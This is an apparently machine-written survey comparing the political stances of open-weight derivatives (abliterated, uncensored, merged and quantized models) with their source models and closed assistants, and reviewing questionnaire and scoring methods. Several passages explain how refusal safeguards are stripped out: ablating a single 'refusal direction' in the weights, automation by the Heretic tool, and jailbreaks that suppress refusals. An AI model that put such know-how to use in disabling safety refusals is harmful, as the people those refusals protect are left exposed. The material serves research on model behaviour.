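# Political and Moral Stances of Open-Weight Model Derivatives Compared with Their Source Models and Closed Assistants

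## The models being compared and how they descend from one another

An open-weight language model is one that anyone can download, run and alter, because its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, are public. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Mistral AI's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen. A closed assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, stays on its company's servers, and people can use it only through an app or a programming interface. Many people who download an open-weight model change it and publish the result on a public model-sharing site, or hub. Hugging Face is by far the most important hub. Often their main aim is to stop the model from refusing requests.

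This practice raises the question of whether a model's opinions survive when someone removes its refusals. It also raises the question of whether the models on a hub together cover a wider range of political and moral positions than the large companies' closed assistants. Thousands of altered models might all keep the opinions of the few models they came from, in which case the hub would offer only a handful of outlooks. No published study appears to have given a standard political or value questionnaire to a large matched set of models before and after their refusals were removed, so much of the answer to the first question has to come from smaller or related experiments.

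### One family, from Llama 3 8B down

Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, has descendants of most kinds. The family starts with a pretrained base model, which was trained only to continue text. Given the opening lines of a conservative editorial or a socialist pamphlet, it will continue in the same voice. It has no settled pattern of refusing, and it is not obvious which opinions would count as its own. Meta then trained the base model further on requests and suitable answers to produce Llama 3 8B Instruct. This instruction-tuned model answers questions in a fairly steady manner and declines some of them. Before this further training, it makes little sense to speak of a model's stance, meaning the answer it gives to a contested question when it does answer.

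Most later derivatives are made by people other than the original developer. An uncensored fine-tune is a model that someone has trained on examples with the refusals removed. One example is dolphin-2.9-llama3-8b, which appears in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of uncensored models. Fine-tuning can change every parameter or only a small added set. The new examples also carry the opinions of whoever wrote them, so the model's stances can change for reasons unrelated to refusal.

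To make an abliterated model, such as Daredevil-8B-abliterated, its maker edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads the model to refuse, without training on new examples. A merge combines the parameters of several models into one. SwallowMaid-8B-L3-SPPO-abliterated, for example, blends six models, two of them uncensored, in three stages. A merge's stances have to come from some mixture of its parents, and no single parent serves as a comparison.

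A partisan fine-tune is the only kind of derivative meant to change the model's opinions, which its maker does by training it on text chosen for its politics. Lin and colleagues describe an extreme example from another family, a small model called Pythia fine-tuned on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. A quantized copy is the same model with its parameters stored at lower precision so that it fits on a smaller machine. *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML*, for instance, comes in versions from 8 bits per parameter down to 2. People who make quantized copies don't intend to change the model's opinions, but rounding alters nearly every parameter.

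The phrase "base model" has two meanings. Researchers mostly use it for the pretrained model, but on the Hugging Face hub it means whatever model the uploader started from. *Model Cards*, Hugging Face's documentation for the description file that accompanies each model, describes a field for the base model and lists four relations to it, namely finetune, adapter (a small set of added parameters), merge and quantized. Its example of a base model is zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model, which is not a base model in the researchers' sense. There is no separate relation for weight editing, so abliterated models have to be given one of these four labels. Less ambiguous terms are "pretrained base" for the text-continuing model, "source model" for the model a derivative came from (usually an instruction-tuned one), and "derivative" for anything made by fine-tuning, merging, editing or compressing another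 model.

A model can be several generations removed from its source. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7% of Hugging Face downloads go to models that have been through two or more rounds of derivation. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced the family trees of 1.86 million models and found that members of the same family share more traits than unrelated models do. The traits were things like licence and language, not opinions, but the resemblance is still a reason to hesitate before treating a hundred Llama derivatives in a survey as a hundred independent observations.

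### From filtered data to a single direction

The first widely known uncensored models date from 2023. In *Uncensored Models*, the developer Eric Hartford explained that open chat models of the time had learned to converse from ChatGPT's answers, and so had picked up its refusals and what Hartford called its liberal and progressive bias. Hartford filtered the refusals and biased answers out of the training data and trained again. According to its model card, one of the resulting models, *Wizard Vicuna 13B Uncensored*, was meant to have no built-in alignment, so that "alignment (of any sort) can be added separately".

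Hartford made an uncensored WizardLM by returning to its pretrained base, LLaMA, and repeating WizardLM's training with the filtered data, rather than by altering WizardLM itself. The censored and uncensored versions are therefore siblings, and a difference between them combines the effects of the missing refusals, everything else the filter removed, and variation between training runs. An abliterated model descends directly from its source model and has the same weights apart from the edit, so comparing those two is the cleaner test of whether opinions depend on refusal.

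The idea behind that edit became public on 27 April 2024, in a post by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*. The full paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), covers 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. While a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers at every layer, called its activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In each of the 13 models, the team found one direction in this space that controls refusal. When they erased the activations' component along that direction, the model stopped refusing harmful instructions, and when they added it, the model refused harmless ones. Refusal ablation makes the erasure permanent by building it into the weights. According to the abstract, this has "minimal effect on other capabilities".

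If that is right, erasing the refusal direction should leave opinions unchanged, since they presumably depend on other directions. Suppose a model's stance on rent control also corresponds to a direction. Erasing the refusal direction then shifts that stance by the overlap between the two directions multiplied by how strongly the question triggers refusal. If either is close to zero, the stance barely changes. Questions that the source model answers readily should therefore get the same answers after the edit, and any changes should occur mostly on questions it used to decline or half decline. This prediction is inferred from an idealised picture rather than measured.

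*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derived a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal and found them distinct. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for refusals where the model lacks an ability or needs more detail. Ablation left several components of refusal in place, which the paper explains by a common core with extra features that shape how each kind of refusal sounds. An edit aimed at dangerous requests might therefore only partly remove a model's polite deflections about abortion. The abliterated model would then look as neutral as its source, and a questionnaire would show the two agreeing even though both had declined to answer.

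A bigger worry is that the edit may also affect hedging, because the training that teaches a model to refuse also teaches it to hedge and to say that an AI has no political views. If hedging and refusal rely on the same internal mechanisms, an edit that targets refusal will disrupt both. On many contested questions the source model only hedges, so a derivative that no longer hedges will take a position where the source model took none. It would be a mistake to call this a change of opinion, but a scoring scheme that counts hedging as a centrist answer would record it as one.

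Some later work instead suggests a clean separation between refusing a request and recognising it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues (2025), whose findings *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found a different direction for each. A jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals) can suppress the refusal while the model still internally marks the request as harmful. This makes it more plausible that a model's judgments can remain after its refusals are removed, although a jailbreak doesn't edit the weights and recognising harm is narrower than holding a moral view.

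### How many uncensored models there are

Hugging Face hosted 2.43 million public model repositories at the start of 2026 and 2.96 million by the end of July, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, its article on Hugging Face's summer survey. The total had passed 3 million by 1 December, with more than 170,000 derivatives of Qwen, according to *Hugging Face报告*, an article on the autumn edition from the news site 凤凰网 (2026). In the summer survey, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of downloads.

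Two surveys have tried to count uncensored models. Lin and colleagues collected 17,104 related models from Hugging Face, with data up to 1 July 2025, and classed 11,598 of them as uncensored. They used a classifier to infer each model's status from its description, training data and ancestry, rather than running every model. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026 and counts only models whose safety behaviour someone had deliberately altered, along with their merges and compressed copies.

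| | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncensored models, total | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Originals | 1,620 trained or fine-tuned, 548 abliterated | 3,471 of all kinds |
| Merges | 744 | 547 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |

Compressed copies make up about three quarters of the first collection and two thirds of the second. Measuring the range of opinion across all these repositories would therefore count many models several times, since the copies differ only by rounding error. These proportions also don't show which formats people run. Sokhansanj, in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that more than half of the uncensored models were packaged for consumer hardware, but the full-precision and 16-bit versions had the most downloads.

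The average of 15,461 downloads per model in Lin and colleagues is skewed by a few very popular entries. The top ten account for nearly half of all downloads in the collection, and five of those ten are pretrained bases. One of them, Mistral-7B-v0.1, has almost 20 million downloads and is included because it has no moderation, although nobody removed refusals from it. Two more of the ten are Mistral AI's own instruction-tuned releases. Popular third-party derivatives have fewer downloads, but the numbers are not trivial. In June 2026, a Hugging Face listing showed 437,000 downloads for one uncensored version of Google's Gemma 4.

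10a Labs estimated that about 89 new originals were released each month before November 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards, once a tool called Heretic had automated refusal ablation. By the first quarter of 2026, Heretic accounted for 54% of new originals. Evidence from the fine-tunes of 2023 may therefore be a poor guide to the typical uncensored model of 2026. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that more than 6,500 models on the hub were tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" in July 2026. That is lower than either survey's total, presumably because many uploaders do not use the tags.

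Ancestry is much more concentrated than these totals suggest. In 10a Labs' data, 57% of the entries descend from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Llama, Gemma and Mistral supply 84% of the identified Western share, and Qwen supplies 80% of the Chinese share. Together, these four families account for roughly three quarters of all entries. Most makers do not seem to have political aims. Lin and colleagues sorted makers' declared purposes into ten groups, none of them political. The most common were general uncensored content and erotic role-play.

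### Three rival expectations

The simplest expectation is that abliteration leaves a model's opinions intact. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that the edit "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing more. If so, an abliterated model and its source should agree on every question they both answer, and the models on the hub should hold about the same range of opinions as their few source families, except for any that someone has trained towards a particular politics.

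Hartford's essay suggests instead that removing refusals releases opinions the original training had suppressed. "Democrats deserve their model. Republicans deserve their model," he wrote, and he saw a model free of OpenAI's alignment as the starting point for building them. If a liberal lean came in along with the refusals, removing the refusals should consistently move models away from that lean across families. But this prediction is weakened by Hartford's own account, in which ChatGPT passed on its bias through the answers it gave as well as those it withheld. Filtering out refusals and openly moralising replies leaves thousands of ordinary answers in the training data, with whatever slant they have, and refusal ablation does not change the training data at all.

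Alternatively, the alterations might disturb opinions at random. Editing, merging and rounding change weights that also affect other behavior. The people making these changes vary in skill, and 61% of the producers 10a Labs identified had published only one uncensored model. Random damage should move some models left and others right, and should be worst in the most heavily altered files. It would also make the hub's models look more politically diverse, because an erratic model can land anywhere on a political chart. A wide scatter of scores is therefore as consistent with random damage as with real variety of opinion. Distinguishing between them requires repeating and rewording the questions, and comparing the answers with those of a source model.

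## How stances are scored and how a spread of models is measured

Researchers mostly measure a model's stances with questionnaires written for people. A very common one is the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, 2024). A weighted sum of the answers gives a position on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian), each running from −10 to 10. According to *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), only 18 of the statements count towards the economic score, against 43 for the social one, so a few changed answers can move a model quite far along the economic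 axis.

Two axes combine opinions that people can hold separately, such as views on trade and on war. In *Next Leaderboard Update Plans*, a Hugging Face discussion about testing uncensored models, one contributor instead recommended the 9axes quiz, which separately scores pairs such as globalist–isolationist and militarist–pacifist. The leaderboard's maintainer replied that people would still want to sort models from left to right, and that political camps change sides on some of these axes. *Political Plasticity* (2026) describes a smaller test with ten questions on economic freedom and ten on personal freedom, including "Should all voluntary human sports, no matter how violent, be legal?"

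One advantage of national election surveys is that political scientists wrote them for research and tried to avoid partisan wording. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) took questions from the British, American and Australian election studies and put them all on a five-point scale. A typical item from the British study is the statement that government should redistribute income from the better off to the less well off. Voting-advice questionnaires, which match citizens with parties, cover more specific policies. One of the 75 questions in Switzerland's Smartvote is "Should Switzerland introduce a national minimum wage of CHF 4,000 per month?" In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) placed 66 models among the 184 elected members of parliament who had also filled in the Smartvote questionnaire.

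The World Values Survey covers broader attitudes in dozens of countries. In one item, respondents rate from 1 to 10 how important it is to them to live in a democracy. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes a check on whether models answer related questions consistently. GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers were only 50% consistent on democracy and on atheism, so it is doubtful that the model had a stance on either. Moral dilemmas usually offer two actions, such as letting a runaway tram kill five people or diverting it so that it kills one.

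The choice of test can change the result. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing earlier research in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. But when Barmettler had models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, most sided more with centrist parties than with the left-wing parties they had matched on Smartvote. The choice of test matters less when comparing an altered model with its source, since both can take the same one, but this discrepancy is a good reason to distrust any general claim that a group of models is left-wing.

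### Multiple choice and free writing

A forced-choice test requires the model to pick one of the listed answers, because many models otherwise won't. When Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the Political Compass Test without requiring a choice, four gave no usable answers, and even the most compliant gave none for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of 100 unusable replies, 63% argued both sides, 22% argued for one side and 6% refused outright. When the prompt required a choice, GPT-3.5 mostly picked an answer and GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt added "or I will lose my job".

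Forced choice therefore tends to produce a definite score even for a model that would normally take no side. With free writing, the model writes an essay or reply, and a judge (usually another language model) decides which side the text takes. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for blog posts, opinion pieces and other texts that took a clear stance on the same 62 statements. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the statements in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing, so the multiple-choice format may have encouraged agreement. Most of the switches moved the models rightward on economics and towards the libertarian end on social questions.

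Newer models show a similar gap between multiple-choice and free-text scores. Across seven open-weight models, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that the two correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases. Studies disagree about how forced choice affects answers. According to *GYROval* (2026), one team found that models' choices became close to random after corrections for the order and labels of the options, another found that cultural leanings grew stronger when the fixed choices were removed, and a third found that answers were fairly consistent across formats.

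A rigid answer format can make models look more alike than they are. In *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, Parikh (2026) asked models for single words, first in plain chat and then in JSON, a structured data format. For the prompt "Pick a word", the most common answer's share rose from 41% in chat to 64% in JSON. None of the questions were political, but requiring machine-readable answers in a political questionnaire could plausibly narrow the differences between models in the same way. Scoring can also exaggerate differences when models can't follow the format. MythoMax, a community-made merge, produced a valid table row in another format only about 1% of the time, and naive scoring treated its malformed replies as unusual answers. This risk is greater for a hub full of small and merged models than for a few commercial assistants.

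Free writing avoids the format problem but depends on the judge. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had models respond to politicians' social media posts and checked a sample of the judge's verdicts by hand. The judge was right on 31 of 35 direct replies and 28 of 35 comments written to accompany a shared post. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on the category of 70% to 78% of the open-weight models' replies, but only 40% to 58% of the closed models' replies. Perhaps the closed models wrote more balanced answers, which are harder to classify. Judging errors add scatter to scores, and here they would add more to the closed models' scores than to the open-weight models' scores.

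### Why a refusal is not a centrist answer

Studies often score a model's refusal to answer at the midpoint of the scale, which can make the model look moderate when it has taken no position. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives an example from a question about abortion, scored from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). DeepSeek took no position in 76% of its answers, and scoring those at 5 made it look moderate. But the positions it did take averaged about 0.1 for scripted users who came across as strongly conservative and up to 8.2 for other groups of users. Timoneda also counts a balanced summary without a verdict as a refusal, since presenting both sides is not the same as holding a moderate view.

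Some tests give credit for neutrality by design. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a German voting-advice test that gives a model two points for sharing a party's position and one point if only one of the two is neutral. A model that always answered "neutral" would get half the possible points with every party that always took a side. Automated measures of bias can be worse. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports that one classifier flagged none of the refusals as a problem, while a word list flagged all of them only because the software split "can't" in two and "can" was on the list.

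Suppose a source model answers 40 of 100 questions, with an average of −6 on a scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right). It refuses the other 60, which the researchers score as 0, so its overall score is −2.4. A derivative with the refusals removed gives the same 40 answers and also answers the other 60, again averaging −6. Its score is −6, so it seems to have moved 3.6 points to the left. If the 60 new answers averaged +2 instead, its score would be −1.2, and it would seem to have moved to the right. No stance has changed in either case, because the source model had none on those 60 questions.

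Midpoint scoring also distorts comparisons between groups. If ten models' answers all average −6 but the models refuse between 0% and 90% of the questions, their scores would range from −6 to −0.6, which looks like a range of opinion. Closed assistants that refuse most political questions would score near zero however much their answers differed. A hub with many uncensored models would then look more varied than the assistants only because its models refuse less.

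Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, separated refusing from leaning with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate pupils' ability and the difficulty of each question together. They wrote 105 statements about social and economic policy and collected 105 free-text replies to each from six models. These were GPT-3.5, the small Llama 3.2 1B, and a liberal and a conservative fine-tune of each. Another model sorted the replies into four degrees of agreement plus "prefer not to answer". The first stage of the analysis estimates the probability that a model declines statement $i$. In its standard form, the equation is

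$$P(\text{declines } i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_i(\theta - \beta_i)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to decline, $\beta_i$ is the value of $\theta$ above which a model is more likely than not to decline statement $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is how sharply the statement separates models that decline from models that answer. The second stage leaves out the declined replies and uses the degrees of agreement in the remaining replies to estimate a new $\theta$, which measures left–right lean.

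GPT-3.5 declined 92.55% of the time and Llama 55.02%, while the partisan fine-tunes declined between 0.42% and 12.56%. In the remaining answers, the unmodified Llama fell between its liberal and conservative versions. Wachter and colleagues concluded that off-the-shelf models are less biased than earlier studies had suggested. That goes further than the evidence, because refusing often is not the same as being balanced, which is why the scoring has two stages. GPT-3.5's lean is measured from about 7% of its replies, possibly to the least sensitive statements, and Llama could fall between two deliberately partisan models without being neutral.

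The method would still work for comparing a source model with its abliterated version. Refusal ablation should produce a large change in the first stage, and the second stage would show whether the model's lean had changed too.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), which applies the European Social Survey to models, uses a simpler method and leaves out of its main analysis any question that at least one model refused completely. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes the most sensitive questions. The dropped questions include those on the respondent's own left–right position and on how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work, the two that human respondents most often declined to answer.

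Another option is to calculate the lowest and highest scores that the missing answers allow. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes how Dominitz and Manski did this for election polls with response rates below 2%, where pollsters normally assume that people who don't respond resemble those who do. In the example above, the source model's 60 missing answers could average anything from −10 to 10, so its full score could be anywhere from −8.4 to 3.6, a range that includes the derivative's −6.

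Hedging needs its own score too, because an edit meant to reduce refusal may also reduce hedging. The rubric in *Clash of Languages* (2026) has a judge rate refusal, hedging and even-handedness separately. This only works if the judge can recognise hedging reliably, but the automated judges tried in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) did not agree reliably on subjective properties.

### Measuring how far apart models are

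The simplest measure of spread is the range, the highest score in a group minus the lowest, but it depends on only two models. The standard deviation uses every model's score. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the group's mean, or roughly how far a typical model lies from that mean. The mean pairwise distance is the average distance between all possible pairs of models, and it can also be computed across several axes at once or across whole sets of answers.

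*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that responses can only be homogeneous relative to some reference, so each of these numbers needs a comparison. Barmettler compared models with politicians. On Smartvote, the average agreement between pairs of leading models was 92.3%, compared with 88.6% between members of the same Swiss party.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. To compare two such patterns of answers, researchers often use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' answer shares and $M$ is their average, then

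$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \frac{P+Q}{2}$$

where the sums run over the possible answers. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) uses this version, in bits, which gives 0 for identical patterns and at most 1. Say one model agrees with a statement 90% of the time and disagrees 10% of the time, while another splits evenly. Their average is 70% agree and 30% disagree. The first model's sum is about 0.168 and the second's about 0.126, and half of each adds up to a divergence of 0.147. For a whole group, one can average this over all pairs of models and all questions.

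If each model answers only once, or always gives the same answer, the divergence on a question is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of questions on which two models disagree. The divergence also ignores the order of the answer options, so "agree" is as far from "strongly agree" as from "strongly disagree". The earth-mover's distance, one of the measures in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), accounts for this order.

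The divergence also depends on how researchers ask for the answers. In the same paper's tests on an American survey, the divergence between models and people was 0.056 to 0.090 when the models gave single answers, but 0.011 to 0.023 when they estimated the whole distribution. The Jensen–Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence, so the divergence of 0.147 above corresponds to a distance of 0.383. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that either measure can be small even when a model leaves out an opinion entirely. If people choose three answers in shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a model gives 70%, 30% and 0%, the divergence is only about 0.05, although the model never gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

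### Why a large hub looks wide

The range of scores tends to be wider in a larger sample because the sample is more likely to include rare, extreme scores. If closed assistants and hub models were equally diverse, with both sets of scores following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points, the expected range would be about 31 points for ten assistants and about 65 points for a thousand hub models.

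The general formula for the expected range of $n$ independent draws is

$$E[R_n] = \sigma\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1 - \Phi(x)^n - (1-\Phi(x))^n\right]dx$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a draw falls below $x$ on a normal scale with a standard deviation of 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that $x$ lies between the lowest and the highest draw. It grows with $n$ at every point on the scale.

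| Models tested | Expected range, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11 |
| 10 | 31 |
| 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 65 |
| 10,000 | 77 |

The standard deviation stays near 10 however many models the researcher tests, and the mean pairwise distance stays near 11.3. Both are better measures for this comparison, although they are still rough with ten assistants. The standard deviation of ten such scores will fall between about 5.5 and 14.5 in 95% of samples. To compare ranges fairly, the researcher could repeatedly draw ten hub models at random and count how often their range exceeds that of the ten assistants.

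The example assumes independent draws, but hub models are far from independent. A thousand exact copies of ten models would have the same range as the ten. But measuring many near-copies can widen the range by itself, because every score contains some error from random answering, quantization or damage. A thousand models with identical opinions, each measured with a random error of 3 points, would have an expected range of about 19 points.

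Copies also affect the standard deviation, because the family with the most copies gets the most weight. One remedy is to count each family once. Barmettler repeated the Smartvote analysis with 27 family averages instead of 66 individual models and reached the same conclusions.

The range is still useful for checking whether the hub has any model far to the right, since one is enough. It can't show that hub models are generally more diverse, and an extreme score needs retesting before anyone treats it as an extreme opinion.

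### The range of a single model

All of these measures give each model one position, the one it takes by default, but many models will also argue for other positions on request. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) measured this range by asking models for an essay on each Political Compass statement, first without a role and then in eight extreme political roles. A judge scored the essays, and each model's range was the share of the compass that its positions enclosed.

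The spread between models can differ from the range of positions each model will argue. Ten assistants with the same default position have no spread, even if each will write a persuasive essay for any party, while a group of partisan fine-tunes may have a wide spread even though each repeats a single line and has almost no range. Refusal ablation could plausibly widen what a model will argue for without changing its default stance, so a survey of default answers would miss the change. A model that fails to argue a position in this test may be refusing, or it may just be bad at playing the role, which is a real possibility with small models.

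## Pretrained and instruction-tuned versions compared: where the shared lean comes from

A derivative starts with its source model's stances. The source is usually an instruction-tuned model, and those tend to lean left. *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (Neuman, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) counted a dozen studies from 2022 to 2025 that reported a left lean in language models and none that reported the opposite.

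Post-training turns a pretrained base model into an assistant. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, followed by preference optimization, in which it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. People who build on the pretrained base can avoid the left lean if it enters during post-training. But if it comes from the pretraining text, their models will inherit it from the base unless someone trains it away.

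### The same questionnaire before and after post-training

In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models, including four pretrained bases from the Falcon, Llama 2 and Mistral families, on 89 statements from the Political Compass Test and the World Values Survey. GPT-4 wrote two more versions of each statement, one reworded and one reversed so that agreeing with it meant taking the opposite side. The researchers put every version to each model in ten ways, three times each, and collected 88,110 responses. Nearly all were free text, which a classifier sorted into agreement, disagreement and neutrality.

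To score a model, Faulborn and colleagues took the share of its answers that agreed with right-wing statements and subtracted the share that disagreed, which gives $B_{\text{right}}$. They did the same for left-wing statements to get $B_{\text{left}}$. The model's lean is then

$$\text{lean} = \frac{B_{\text{right}} - B_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). The bases all scored around zero, and in all three families the instruction-tuned versions were clearly further left. No model was clearly on the right.

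The base models' scores are very uncertain. The smaller Llama 2 base model scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when asked to "please respond" to the statement. Most of the instruction-tuned models changed much less with the wording. A score of zero is also ambiguous. A model that agreed with everything would score zero because its $B$ would be 1 on both sides, and a model that answered at random would also score zero on average.

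In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared models with American voters on 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 people, and a similar set from 2024. On their scale for 2022, strong Democrats averaged −3.06 and strong Republicans about 4.2. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each version every question ten times, five with "Support" listed first and five with "Oppose" first, and used its most common answer.

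On the 2022 questions, the tuned versions all scored around −2.75, close to the average strong Democrat. On the 2024 questions, they scored between −1.84 and −2.66, while strong Democrats averaged −2.53. The base models scored within about a point of voters who leaned towards neither party, except for Llama 3.1 70B, whose base scored −1.73 on the 2022 questions, between weak and strong Democrats. From base to tuned version, Qwen shifted left by 3.4 points on the 2022 questions and 3.0 on the 2024 questions, Falcon by 2.9 and 2.4, and Llama by 1.0 and 1.6. The three base models were about 2.4 points apart on the 2022 questions, but after tuning by three different developers their scores were nearly the same.

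Aldahoul and colleagues concluded that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it, and found that it also makes the answers more consistent. The base models gave a near-even mix of liberal and conservative answers, making them about as consistent as a typical voter, or less so. The tuned versions were about as consistent as strong partisans.

The evidence from Neuman and colleagues is weaker. They tested a single pair of models, Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version, on 12 scales from political science and psychology, and found the Instruct version 11% more liberal on average. But most of that comes from the sexism scale, where the difference was 95%. Without it, the average difference is about 3%. On four scales, including party identification and empathy, the Instruct version was more conservative.

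The base model had strongly agreed with every statement on the sexism scale, such as "Women seek to gain power by getting control over men". It also scored 68 out of 72 on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism. Yet on a Pew index that offers a choice between two statements on each of ten issues, it chose the liberal statement all ten times. These results more likely reflect a tendency to agree with whatever statement the model is given than a political outlook. Post-training probably removed that tendency.

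### Can a questionnaire detect a lean in a base model?

Pretrained base models continue text, so when given a questionnaire item they may answer it, add another item to the list or contradict what they just wrote. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024), an early comparison, also found base models near the political centre, but called the result "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive" because the models' answers were so often incoherent.

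A base model's incoherent replies can hide its political lean. Suppose a model would score −0.4 on Faulborn and colleagues' scale if it always answered the question, but only a quarter of its replies do so and the rest are random, averaging zero. Its expected score is −0.1. If post-training teaches it to answer every time, its score moves to −0.4. Post-training then appears to have pushed the model left, even though its underlying lean hasn't changed.

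Random answering alone probably can't explain the shifts that Aldahoul and colleagues found. When they swapped the order of the options, each base model gave the same answer to more than 85% of the questions. Random answers would match about half the time, so at most about 30% of a model's answers were random. If random answers score about zero, a model with a hidden lean of −2.75 would still score about −1.9. The Llama base scored −1.73, which is close to that, so it could already have had this lean. But the Falcon and Qwen bases scored slightly above zero in 2022, which is much too far right for random answers to have hidden such a lean.

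This argument has a gap. Swapping the options detects a model that always picks the first one, and Aldahoul and colleagues excluded the base version of Mistral Nemo because it did so on every question. But swapping doesn't detect a model that tends to pick "Support" wherever the word appears. Such a model would give the same answers in both orders and end up with a mixture of liberal and conservative positions, much like the one they found in the base models.

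Free writing avoids the problem of answer options. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared six base models with 20 conversational models in four ways. One was a set of three political orientation tests, on which the base models again scored near the centre. For the other three, the models wrote policy recommendations and commented on 290 public figures. Rozado measured whether the texts used more phrases typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress, which side the recommendations took, and how favourably the commentary treated politicians on the left and right. On all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left and the conversational models leaned further left.

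At least some base models that score as centrist on a political test show a slight lean in their writing. Rozado offered two explanations for the difference between base and conversational models. Post-training may magnify a small initial lean, or it may be politically neutral and only make an existing lean easier to measure, because the incoherent text that base models produce weakens the signal in free writing as well as on tests.

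*Hidden Persuaders* (2024) helps to choose between these explanations. It compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen 1.5 72B on questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, and measured how much more positive the answers about Biden were than those about Trump.

| Type of question | Gap in favour of Biden, bases | Gap in favour of Biden, tuned versions |
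|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.127 | 0.184 |
| Positive aspects of their policies | 0.070 | 0.159 |
| Negative aspects of their policies | 0.012 | 0.117 |

The base models already favoured Biden. Their gap was 69% as large as the tuned versions' on neutral questions but only 10% as large on negative ones. If the base models had the same lean as the tuned versions and were only less coherent, all three gaps should be smaller by roughly the same proportion. Unless the base models were far less coherent on the negative questions, post-training must have changed how the models treat the two men, perhaps by making them more reluctant to criticise Biden than Trump.

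A base model may also not have a single political lean. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave 84 sentence openings to the same Llama 3.1 8B pair that Neuman and colleagues tested. The base model continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". The Instruct version gave balanced summaries of both topics. A base model's average score may therefore depend mostly on which kinds of speaker the questions lead it to imitate.

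Tam found that the Instruct version wrote neutral text for all 84 openings, and suggested that forced choice might have caused the left lean in other studies. Forced choice could explain part of the lean on questionnaires, but it can't explain the whole lean, because Rozado and *Hidden Persuaders* also found it in free writing. Tam's openings also let the model describe an issue without recommending anything, whereas Rozado asked for recommendations.

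### What the training text contains

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that the lean begins in pretraining. It examines both the training text and the resulting models, which is rarely possible because most companies publish the weights but not the data. For OLMo 3 7B, the researchers had the data and the model at several stages of training.

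They sampled documents from each dataset and had two language models classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

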